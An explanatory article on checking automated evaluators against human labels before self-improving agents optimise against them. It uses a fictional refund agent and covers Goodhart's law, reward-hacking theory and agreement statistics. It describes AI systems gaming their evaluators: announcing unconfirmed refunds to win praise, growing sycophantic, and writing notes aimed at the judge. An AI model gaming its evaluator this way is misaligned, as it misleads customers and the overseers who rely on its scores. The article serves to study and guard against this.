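# Validating an automated evaluator against human labels before a self-improving agent is optimised against it

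## Self-improving agents and the evaluators that gate their changes

A self-improving agent is a software system that uses a large language model to carry out tasks and then uses the record of that work to change itself. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold around the model (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). In their account, self-improvement occurs when a signal produced by the agent's own activity leads to a change in θ or Σ that outlasts the task. An evaluator usually decides which changes to keep. An evaluator is any automatic procedure that scores the agent's work, such as a second language model instructed to grade transcripts (an LLM judge) or a rule applied to what users do. If the evaluator rewards something other than correct work,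 the agent will change to produce more of what is rewarded. The main way to detect this problem is to compare the evaluator's scores with human verdicts on a sample of the work, and this should be done before the agent starts optimising for the score.

An online shop might use a customer-service agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, then either issues the refund or explains why it can't. Its behaviour depends on a page or two of written instructions. Each night the agent rewrites those instructions, and the shop keeps the new version if inferred customer satisfaction goes up.

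The shop is fictional, but commercial practice is close to it. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, advertises a product that turns signals from live conversations into updates overnight, though a person still reviews the updates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports months of running loops that rewrite prompts to score better with an LLM judge, in contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment.

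### One turn of the loop

1. During the day the agent acts. Say it handles 1,000 refund requests under its current instructions.
2. The shop's system collects what customers leave behind: their words, how long they stayed, whether they came back.
3. An evaluator turns each conversation into a score, perhaps from 1 (furious) to 7 (delighted).
4. At night a language model reads the best and worst conversations and proposes new instructions. It might add a line telling the agent to confirm refunds early and apologise warmly.
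5. A gate, the rule that accepts or rejects a change, compares the new instructions with the old and keeps whichever the evaluator scores higher.
6. The winning version serves the next morning's customers.
7. Their reactions feed the following night's rewrite. From here on, the evaluator is scoring an agent that it helped to shape.

Step 5 is difficult because the new instructions have no scores yet, and the shop can't rerun yesterday's customers to get them. As *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) explains, a deployed agent gets one live attempt at each task and one piece of feedback, after which the user may move on. The shop could try the rewrite on a fraction of tomorrow's customers. According to *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), the cheaper common practice is to have language models play customers with assigned personalities, let an LLM judge score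 the transcripts, and promote the higher-scoring version. This costs a few cents a transcript and needs no labelled production data, but the decision then depends on two models, one imitating customers and one grading the agent.

An evaluator can also gate single attempts. In the experiments in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a small language model works through 30 new tasks a day. An evaluator picks the attempts worth learning from, and a nightly training run adjusts a small set of added weights using only those attempts.

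The surveys classify methods but do not count them, so it is hard to say how often the score comes from the agent itself and how often from users. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feedback from people, feedback from the environment (such as whether a program passes its tests), feedback from AI judges, and feedback whose own criteria change over time. It describes a field moving away from repeated human judgement because of its cost. Self-generated feedback is common. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) marks each method's feedback as internal, external or both, and it labels well-known methods such as Reflexion and Self-Refine internal. User feedback is harder to find. The human feedback in the Liu and Feng survey comes mostly from people comparing outputs for training, though a few systems that draw on user feedback appear under other headings.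 *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) excludes human feedback by definition. Product documentation is a better source for what companies infer from their customers.

### Reading a score, gating on it, training on it

Suppose the shop's evaluator wrongly credits 50 of the day's 1,000 conversations, because those customers thanked the agent for refunds that never went through.

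If a manager only reads the score, the damage is a report that overstates success by five percentage points. The agent itself doesn't change, and the manager can compare a few transcripts with the payment records and discount the figure.

The same mistake does more harm in a gate, because competing versions of the agent may differ in how many such conversations they produce. A version told to announce refunds before the payment system confirms them will produce more grateful customers and more missing payments. The evaluator scores that version higher, and the next day all 1,000 customers get it. Each night, the loop has another chance to find a rewrite that exploits the error. Bodhwani and colleagues point out that teams optimise against gates as well as reading them. This raises the problems of Goodhart's law (a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target) and reward hacking,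 where a system raises its score without doing the task.

Training turns the 50 conversations into lessons for the model. A wrong lesson teaches the model to repeat the failure, Kongsilp observes, and the next day's attempts come from a model that has already learned it. The evaluator that passed the first batch will probably pass the second. The damage is also harder to repair. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights, which are slower and more global. The shop could restore an old copy of the weights, but someone would first have to notice the problem, and restoring the copy would also discard the good lessons.

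Wahi responded to problems of this kind by making the LLM judge's verdicts advisory and using a deterministic check for the final decision. For refunds, this check could be a query to the payment ledger. But many customer-service tasks, such as advising customers on which product to buy, have no comparable record to check against.

### What a user's behaviour records

An implicit signal is evidence of a user's opinion that comes from their behaviour or wording rather than from an answer to a direct question. Each signal records an event, so any opinion inferred from it is a guess.

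| Signal | What it directly records | What it leaves open for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | The customer wrote something appreciative | Whether the money moved, or the customer was merely polite |
| Complaint | The customer objected | Whether the agent erred or the policy disappointed |
| Rephrased request | The customer asked again in other words | Whether the agent misunderstood or the request was unclear |
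| Silence | No message arrived within some period | Contentment, distraction, giving up |
| Leaving | The customer closed the chat | The same, plus a possible call to the bank |
| Accepted edit | Someone kept text the agent had proposed | Whether that person checked it |
| Return visit | The customer opened another chat | Loyalty, or the first refund never arriving |

Praise is scarce in user feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user turns in 109 real chatbot conversations, using one category for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing one out without a correction, and asking for clarification. Feedback made up more than half of the later turns, and most of it was negative. Some of the praise was also misleading. In one of their two datasets, many of the prompts that drew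 praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and users praised it for complying. Similarly, a customer might praise the refund agent for making a payment that the policy forbids.

Practitioners disagree about whether a customer's silence should count as success. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 when its agent Fin resolves a conversation. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that a reply such as "Ok thanks" confirms a resolution, while Intercom assumes one if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges even if the customer left out of frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and also requires an AI evaluation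 to find the reply relevant. Kongsilp, by contrast, includes an evaluator that gives no verdict when a user goes silent, settles for less or moves on. These approaches differ partly because a billing rule needs an answer for every conversation, whereas a learning system can discard the ambiguous ones and wait for better evidence.

Accepted edits should be more informative because they come from people who know the job. *Agent-in-the-Loop*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, describes a support system that records whether staff adopted a suggested reply and why. The reasons matter because a hurried employee may send a reply that is good enough but slightly wrong.

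Some systems learn directly from engagement. Coco, the assistant in *Deep Personalization* (2026), offers help unprompted and records a 1 if the user engages with it and a 0 if the user rejects it. It does not separately record whether the help was good. The paper notes that the engagement signal alone could teach the assistant to intervene less and less, so Coco also treats apparent missed opportunities as negative feedback.

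The content of a user's complaint can still help to repair an answer, even where a count of complaints would make a poor score. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked two models to repair them, with and without simulated feedback about the error. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger. They saw similar gains with feedback from real conversations, though in that test the automatic check on whether a repair had worked agreed only weakly with human annotators. Their filter also classified just under half of the real feedback as something that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, for example, has not found an error.

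### Correct, satisfied, engaged

A customer of the shop has returned one of two jackets and is owed £80. The agent apologises and writes that the refund is on its way. But it had given the payment system the wrong item number and carried on despite the resulting error. The customer replies, "Brilliant, thank you so much," and closes the chat.

Correctness is whether the agent did the task as it should have, as judged by someone or something able to see the outcome. Here it did not. Satisfaction, how well the customer felt the interaction went, is about as high as it can be. Engagement, how much the customer keeps using the product, looks poor at first because the chat ended after one reply. Nine days later the customer notices the missing £80 and opens two more chats, both of which an evaluator that rewards return visits would credit to the agent. A correct refusal can produce the opposite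 pattern, as when the agent accurately explains that the return window has closed, and the customer swears at it and never shops there again.

Bodhwani and colleagues measured a case similar to the jacket conversation when they ran one agent under twelve configurations. One configuration capped the number of steps so low that every conversation stopped early and the agent completed no tasks. Human raters still gave its conversations an average satisfaction score of 4.64 out of 7, the second highest of the twelve.

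### What a human label is a label of

A human label is a person's recorded verdict on one piece of the agent's work, given under written instructions. The instructions set the question, which determines what the labeller has to look at. In the jacket case, a labeller asked whether the customer was pleased can read the chat and correctly answer yes, while a labeller asked whether the refund was correct has to check the order, the policy and the payment ledger, and the correct answer is no. An evaluator that perfectly reproduced the customer-satisfaction labels would still count the jacket case as a success, even though the refund was wrong.

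Agreement among labellers does not show which question they answered. The three raters in the *GAUGE* study agreed well about satisfaction, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their labels are therefore a dependable measure of satisfaction, but the agreement is not evidence that they measure correctness. *Learning on the Job* (2026) has a similar ambiguity. Its agent learns from a single bit, which records whether the final database state is right. The paper lists a customer confirming resolution, a downstream check passing and a human review signing off as real-world counterparts of that bit. In the jacket case these would have conflicted, because the customer would have confirmed resolution while a ledger check would have failed. The reviewer's verdict would have depended on whether the reviewer opened the ledger.

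An evaluator has ranking validity if it puts agents in the same order as the true outcome does, and construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. Bodhwani and colleagues measure both. For every agent *a*, they average the evaluator's scores to get *G(a)* and the verified outcomes (1 for success, 0 for failure) to get *R(a)*. Ranking validity is the Spearman rank correlation between *G* and *R* across agents, which equals 1 when the two orders match exactly. For construct validity, they compute a gap, which is the share of conversations rated satisfactory in which the agent had failed the task.

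An evaluator can rank versions of an agent correctly but fail to tell good conversations from bad ones within a version. Suppose three versions of the refund agent get 60, 70 and 80% of refunds right and earn average satisfaction scores of 5.2, 5.5 and 5.9. The scores put the versions in the right order, perhaps because the more capable versions are also more polite. Within each version, however, satisfied customers may be just as likely as dissatisfied ones to be missing money. Ranking validity can be enough for a while if a gate only chooses between whole versions, but it isn't enough for a filter that picks single conversations to learn from. Even the gate is reliable only while politeness and competence rise together, and a nightly rewrite can break that link by improving politeness alone.

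Measuring either property requires a known true outcome, and much of the available evidence takes its outcomes from τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark with retail, airline and telecom tasks (Barres, Dong and colleagues, *τ²-Bench*, 2025). A language model plays the customer, and the agent works with tools and a written policy. In retail and airline tasks, the agent succeeds only if the final database matches the expected one and the agent has given the customer the required information. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives the example of an order whose status must read "refunded". The simulated retail customer sees the conversation but not the database, so it can thank the agent for a refund that never happened.

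## Theory: why agreement with people can break down under optimisation

Suppose the shop has people check 500 of its agent's conversations against the payment ledger, and the evaluator's verdicts match theirs almost every time. This audit shows how the evaluator scores the present agent's work. But the nightly rewrite searches for an agent that works differently, which may produce work the audit never sampled. If the present agent announces a non-existent refund in one conversation out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the audit contains no such conversation, in which case the shop won't learn how the evaluator scores them. If the evaluator scores them highly, a rewrite that makes them common will get through the gate.

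### Errors too rare for the audit

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple model of this problem. An agent can produce one good output or any of several bad ones, and it produces a bad one with small probability ε. An expert would score the good output 0 and a bad one −1, while the evaluator scores the good output 0 and a bad one +γ. The evaluator's mean squared error on the agent's current outputs is ε(1 + γ)². With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, this is only 0.04, so the evaluator would probably pass an audit.

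The agent is then trained on the evaluator's score, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where β measures how strongly training favours high scores. The odds of a bad output start at 1 to 99. With β = 8, training multiplies those odds by about 2,981, which raises bad outputs from 1% to 97% of the agent's work.

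The same paper repeats the calculation with a real language model and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they already believe. The model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time after being optimised against an evaluator that rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers then corrected the evaluator wherever they had a true label. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the model itself, the error after optimisation was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. With 256 labels split about evenly between correct and wrong answers, the error fell to 2.1%. The evaluator had been instructed to reward agreement, so the size of the jump is no guide to deployed systems, but the comparison between the two ways of choosing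 256 labels is more useful.

Their general result is a bound on regret, the shortfall of an agent trained on the corrected evaluator compared with one trained on the true reward:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × error on the labelled sample

The error term is the variance of the remaining difference between the evaluator and the truth. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's frequency after training to its frequency in the distribution that was sampled for labelling. The largest ratio is taken across training on the corrected evaluator, on the truth, and on every blend of the two. An ordinary audit estimates only the error term. If training makes some output 50 times as common as it was in the sampled distribution, the coverage factor is at least 50, and a small error term no longer guarantees much.

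*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for reward models, which are evaluators trained on human preferences. The bound assumes that everything the optimised agent does had some chance of appearing in the training data. One remedy, proposed in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to retrain the reward model as the agent changes, giving more weight to old labels on outputs that resemble the agent's new behaviour. This requires knowing how likely each labelled output was under the model that generated it, and it can't supply labels for behaviour that was never sampled.

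### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which this happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise them.

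Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy is an imperfect measure, so selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quantifies the effect when the score is true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)), so it is smaller than the gain in score but never becomes a loss. With equal variances, a version that scores 2 points above average should be about 1 point better than average.

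In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the agent outside the range where proxy and goal were correlated. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better, and an evaluator trained on those answers will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Causal Goodhart arises when proxy and goal are correlated but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Customers whose refunds arrive tend to say thank you, but an agent that prompts customers to say thank you won't cause more refunds to arrive. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone to game the measure, as an agent would by adding to the transcript a note addressed to the LLM judge.

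Gao and colleagues used this scheme to interpret their measurements of overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the true goal stops improving or gets worse. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a large reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, a method called best-of-*n*, the large model's score followed the curve

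R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved, and β is now just a fitted constant. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Independent normal noise can't produce a peak, so they attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues also point out an omission. With a model in place of people, the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they actually want, and in the jacket case that gap was the whole problem.

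### Quality and pleasing: a worked example

A few lines of algebra are enough to turn a helpful evaluator into a harmful one. Suppose each candidate reply has a quality Q and a degree of pleasingness P, which are independent and normally distributed around zero. The evaluator's signal rewards both:

S = Q + P

The true value to the customer is

U = Q − 0.5P

because pleasing has a cost here. Perhaps the most pleasing replies are the ones that promise a refund before the payment system has confirmed it.

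The covariance between signal and value determines whether selecting on S helps:

Cov(S, U) = Cov(Q + P, Q − 0.5P)
= Var(Q) − 0.5 Cov(Q, P) + Cov(P, Q) − 0.5 Var(P)
= Var(Q) − 0.5 Var(P)

The two middle terms vanish because Q and P are independent. If both standard deviations are 1, the covariance is 0.5. The variance of S is 2 and that of U is 1.25, so the correlation is 0.5/√2.5, or 0.32. This correlation is modest, but many teams would accept it.

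We now generate 16 candidates and keep the one with the highest S. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. S has a standard deviation of √2, so the selected candidate's S averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 above the mean. For jointly normal variables, the expected value of U rises by Cov(S, U)/Var(S) for each unit of S. This ratio is 0.25 here, so selection raises U by about 0.62 on average.

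Some months later, the agent has improved and its candidates are all fairly good, so the standard deviation of Q has fallen to 0.5, with everything else unchanged. Var(Q) is now 0.25, so the covariance of S and U is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and their correlation is −0.32. The variance of S is 1.25, so expected U falls by 0.2 for each unit increase in S. The winning candidate averages 1.97 above the mean on S, so selecting with the same evaluator now lowers U by about 0.4 on average.

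| Candidates per choice | Change in U when the spread of Q is 1 | Change in U when the spread of Q is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +0.36 | −0.23 |
| 16 | +0.62 | −0.39 |
| 100 | +0.89 | −0.56 |

In the second case, quality still rises by about 0.39, but pleasingness rises by 1.58, which subtracts 0.79 and outweighs the gain. When candidates hardly differ in quality, choosing by the evaluator's score mostly selects for pleasingness. The gain and loss cancel when Var(Q) is half of Var(P), at a standard deviation for Q of about 0.71. If Q varies less than that, searching harder makes the result worse.

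The loss of 0.4 is relative to choosing at random among the improved candidates, so the shop may still be better off than when it began. But if each night's candidates vary in the same way around the previous night's winner, the agent loses another 0.4 every night while its score rises by about 2. The original audit was correct about the original candidates, but a second audit of the new ones would show the negative correlation.

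The example assumes that the audit compared competing candidates, but audits often pool different tasks. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge's scores can have a respectable correlation overall but a much weaker one among answers to the same prompt. Bodhwani and colleagues observed a milder form of the narrowing effect. Their LLM judge preferred the worse agent in under 1% of pairs when the two agents differed widely in quality, but in 31% when they were close.

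### Hackable and correlated proxies

Is there any imperfect proxy that is safe to optimise without limit? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Write J₁(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the same under the proxy. A policy here means the agent's whole rule for choosing actions. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

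J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy and worsens the truth.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, since it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is truly worth more. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

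The robot has only eight possible policies. For agents that can vary their behaviour continuously, for instance by choosing actions at random with any probability, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For example, suppose the true reward and the proxy have the same best and worst policies, but a third policy is 40% of the way from worst to best under the true reward and 60% of the way under the proxy. A random mixture that plays the best policy half the time and the worst policy the other half is truly better than the third policy, but the proxy scores it lower.

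For finite sets of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result to require that the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on a single line. A gate that compares a fixed list of prompts chooses from a finite set. But the theorem shows only that some unhackable proxy exists, and a shop that scores satisfaction has no particular reason to think its score is one.

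Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too restrictive in practice. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under behaviour they can imagine, so the paper calls a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A controller optimised for speed blocks the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves faster while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

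This definition fits an audit well. The present agent is the base policy, and the audit estimates *r*. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what optimisation achieves:

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The two σ terms are standard deviations under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the optimised agent's behaviour has moved from that policy. To calculate it, we divide how often the optimised agent takes each action in each state by how often the base policy does, average this ratio over the optimised agent's behaviour, and subtract 1.

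The bound is very loose for the first set of refund candidates, where r = 0.32. Choosing the better of two candidates raises the signal by 0.56 standard deviations with χ² = 1/3, and the bound guarantees a gain in U of about 0.06. The actual gain is 0.20. With three candidates, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. With 16, it allows a loss of 2.8, although the actual result is a gain of 0.62. The bound differs so much from the actual results because it uses only the correlation, while the worked example also assumed that everything was normally distributed. A shop that knows only that its evaluator has a correlation of 0.32 with the truth can therefore be sure of very little about how selection will change U.

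### Heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true value plus error and show that a KL penalty, the usual way to limit drift, may not protect the true value if the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, which makes extreme values relatively common. An agent can then behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce something with an enormous, mistaken score. A reply that scores 1,000 in one conversation out of 200 raises the average by about 5, and under heavy tails the KL penalty for such a strategy shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. The true value ends up no higher than it started. In a similar model, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the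 goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

A bounded score, such as a rating from 1 to 7, rules out the case that Kwa and colleagues describe, but a count of messages or purchases does not, because it has no upper limit. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed.

The favourable theorem requires the error to be independent of the true value as well as light-tailed. The refund example violates independence, because its signal can be written as S = U + 1.5P, and P, the source of the error, also lowers U. Selection can therefore do harm even though every variable is normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimisation. They also show that an unbiased evaluator can fail. If its errors are large for ordinary answers and zero for very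 good or very bad ones, the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary answers it has overrated, and demanding higher scores doesn't keep improving the work.

### Stopping early

If true reward rises before it falls, one could stop optimising near the peak. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Each reward is a direction in a space of possible behaviours. While the agent can move freely in this space, following the proxy also improves the true reward, provided the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the agent reaches the edge of what is possible in its environment. It can then raise the proxy only by moving along that edge, which may lower the true reward.

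Their rule stops the optimisation when the gain in proxy reward per unit of behavioural change drops below a threshold, which depends on the largest plausible angle θ between proxy and truth. In their simulations, the rule prevented the fall in true reward every time. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within angle θ of the proxy might begin to fall. The rule also needs a value for θ. Expert verdicts could provide an estimate, but if it is too small, the protection can fail completely.

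### How often it happens, and when the proxy still helps

These results establish that failure is possible, and in some cases how bad it can get, but not how often it happens. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this, describing hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of their experiments. They call this pervasive, though about four-fifths of the experiments showed no such fall. The environments were small grids, trees and random decision problems, and the proxies were made by blending the true reward with a second random reward. A different way of making proxies would have given a different percentage, and none of these environments resembles a refund desk. Estimating how often real agents fail this way requires experiments and deployment records.

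The theory is more helpful about when an imperfect evaluator is still worth using. In the refund example, selection helps as long as the variance in quality exceeds the variance in pleasingness times the harm per unit of pleasingness. If pleasingness is harmless, selecting on S always improves U, no matter how noisy the signal is. A shop can therefore expect more from its evaluator early on, when some versions of the agent are plainly bad, than later, when it is choosing among good ones.

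An evaluator is also safer when the new agent stays close to the one the shop audited, but similar wording doesn't guarantee that it has. Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a controller that gives insulin to diabetic patients. One policy's individual doses were close to the base policy's, but the small differences accumulated and took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They therefore recommend limiting changes in the situations an agent reaches as well as in its actions. For the refund agent, that would mean comparing the state of orders and payments before and after a rewrite, even if the replies read much the same.

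Finally, new labels are needed as the agent's outputs change. Dandapanthula and colleagues choose what to label by looking at what the model would produce if trained on the uncorrected evaluator, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. The shop could similarly run a night's winning rewrite in a test environment and label those conversations before any customer sees the rewrite. Repeating the process should help further. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* rounds, with a reward model retrained on fresh labels each time, raises the final true score by an amount proportional to log *k*. This assumes the constants in their fitted curve stay the same between rounds, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. By the same estimate, fresh labels don't reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from selecting on noise.

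## Statistics: measuring an evaluator against human labels

Suppose the shop draws 200 of last month's refund conversations at random. For each one, a labeller checks the order, the policy and the payment ledger, then records whether the agent handled the refund correctly. The evaluator has already scored the same conversations from 1 to 7, and the shop counts a score of 5 or more as a pass.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator rejects | Total |
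|---|---|---|---|
| Refund handled correctly | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Refund handled wrongly | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct work that the evaluator passes, here 108/120, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of wrong work that it rejects, here 48/80, or 0.60. The other 32 failures are false accepts, so the false-accept rate is 0.40 (1 minus the specificity). These 32 make up 23% of the 140 passed conversations, and an agent that trains only on passed conversations would learn the wrong lesson from them. Raising the cut-off to 6 would probably catch more failures, but it would also reject more correct work.

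The evaluator and the labeller agree on 108 + 48 = 156 conversations, or 78%. Some of this agreement would occur even if their verdicts were unrelated. The labeller passes 60% of conversations and the evaluator passes 70%, so by chance alone both would pass 42% (0.6 × 0.7) and both would reject 12% (0.4 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement of 0.54 and rescales what is left:

κ = (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.52

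Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

### High agreement from a useless evaluator

If the agent handles 190 of 200 refunds correctly, an evaluator that passes everything agrees with the labeller 95% of the time. Its specificity and kappa are both 0, and its verdicts contain no information about which refunds failed. The table below compares it with the shop's evaluator, whose sensitivity is held at 0.90 and specificity at 0.60 throughout.

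| Refunds handled correctly | Agreement if everything passes | Agreement of the shop's evaluator | Kappa of the shop's evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 78% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 0.41 |
| 95% | 95% | 88.5% | 0.29 |

Once the agent is good, the useless evaluator, which passes everything, has higher raw agreement than the shop's evaluator. Kappa is still higher for the shop's evaluator, but it changes with the base rate, so kappas measured on one agent and on a much better one aren't comparable. Sensitivity and specificity don't change with the base rate. Their sum minus 1, called Youden's *J*, is 0.5 in every row for the shop's evaluator and 0 for the useless one.

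In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight language models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy. But GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that agreement also puts only a loose limit on bias. An evaluator with 95% agreement can overstate one version's accuracy by 5 points and understate another's by 5. Without further assumptions, it is certain to rank two versions correctly only if their true accuracies differ by more than 10 points.

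A fairly accurate judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades models on 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, 80 of which are right. Two newer models get the same 80 right, and one gets 5 more while the other gets 15 more. The better model now disagrees with the judge on 15 questions and the worse model on only 5. The judge therefore scores the better model at 85% and the worse one at 95%, when their true scores are 95% and 85%.

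### Correcting the pass rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

Let θ be the true share of correct work and *p* the evaluator's pass rate. The evaluator passes some good work and some bad work, so

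p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's *J*. For the shop, *p* is 0.70, so θ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which matches the labels.

The raw pass rate is 10 points too high here. It is too high whenever the agent's true accuracy is below 0.80, because false accepts then outnumber false rejections. The two kinds of error cancel at 0.80, and above that the raw rate is too low. The raw rate also understates progress, because a true improvement of 10 points raises it by only 5.

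Now suppose the shop adopts the rewrite about early confirmations and warm apologies, and the pass rate rises to 0.80. The shop labels a new sample and finds that sensitivity is still 0.90, but specificity has dropped to 0.30 because failed refunds now read much like successful ones. The true accuracy is

θ = (0.80 + 0.30 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.30 − 1) = 0.10/0.20 = 0.50

If the shop had reused its old calibration (its earlier estimates of sensitivity and specificity), it would have calculated an accuracy of (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)/0.50 = 0.80 and reported a gain of 20 points, when accuracy had fallen by 10. The raw pass rate rose by 10 points, so the outdated correction makes the error in the comparison larger.

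This example violates Lee and colleagues' assumption that the judge treats correct and incorrect work the same way in the new data as in the calibration data. They note that differences in length or style could break this assumption, and a rewrite selected for its high evaluator score may well change both.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship in reverse, to convert the highest acceptable failure rate into a threshold for the evaluator's rejection rate. If the shop will accept at most 10% failures, and its evaluator still has its original error rates, it should expect the evaluator to reject 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 15% of conversations at that limit. The actual threshold should be below 15%, because the shop has only estimated the error rates.

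When labels are very scarce, a team may be able to give only a range for the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity. For example, with a pass rate of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity known only to lie between 0.50 and 0.70 implies a true accuracy between 0.50 and 0.67. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into the estimation.

### Intervals that include calibration error

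Suppose the evaluator has scored 10,000 conversations and passed 70% of them. The usual 95% interval for a proportion is 0.70 ± 0.009, which is narrow but excludes the true accuracy of 0.60. It covers only the error from sampling conversations. The shop also has to allow for uncertainty about the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity, which it estimated from 120 and 80 labelled conversations.

Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of error:

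Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

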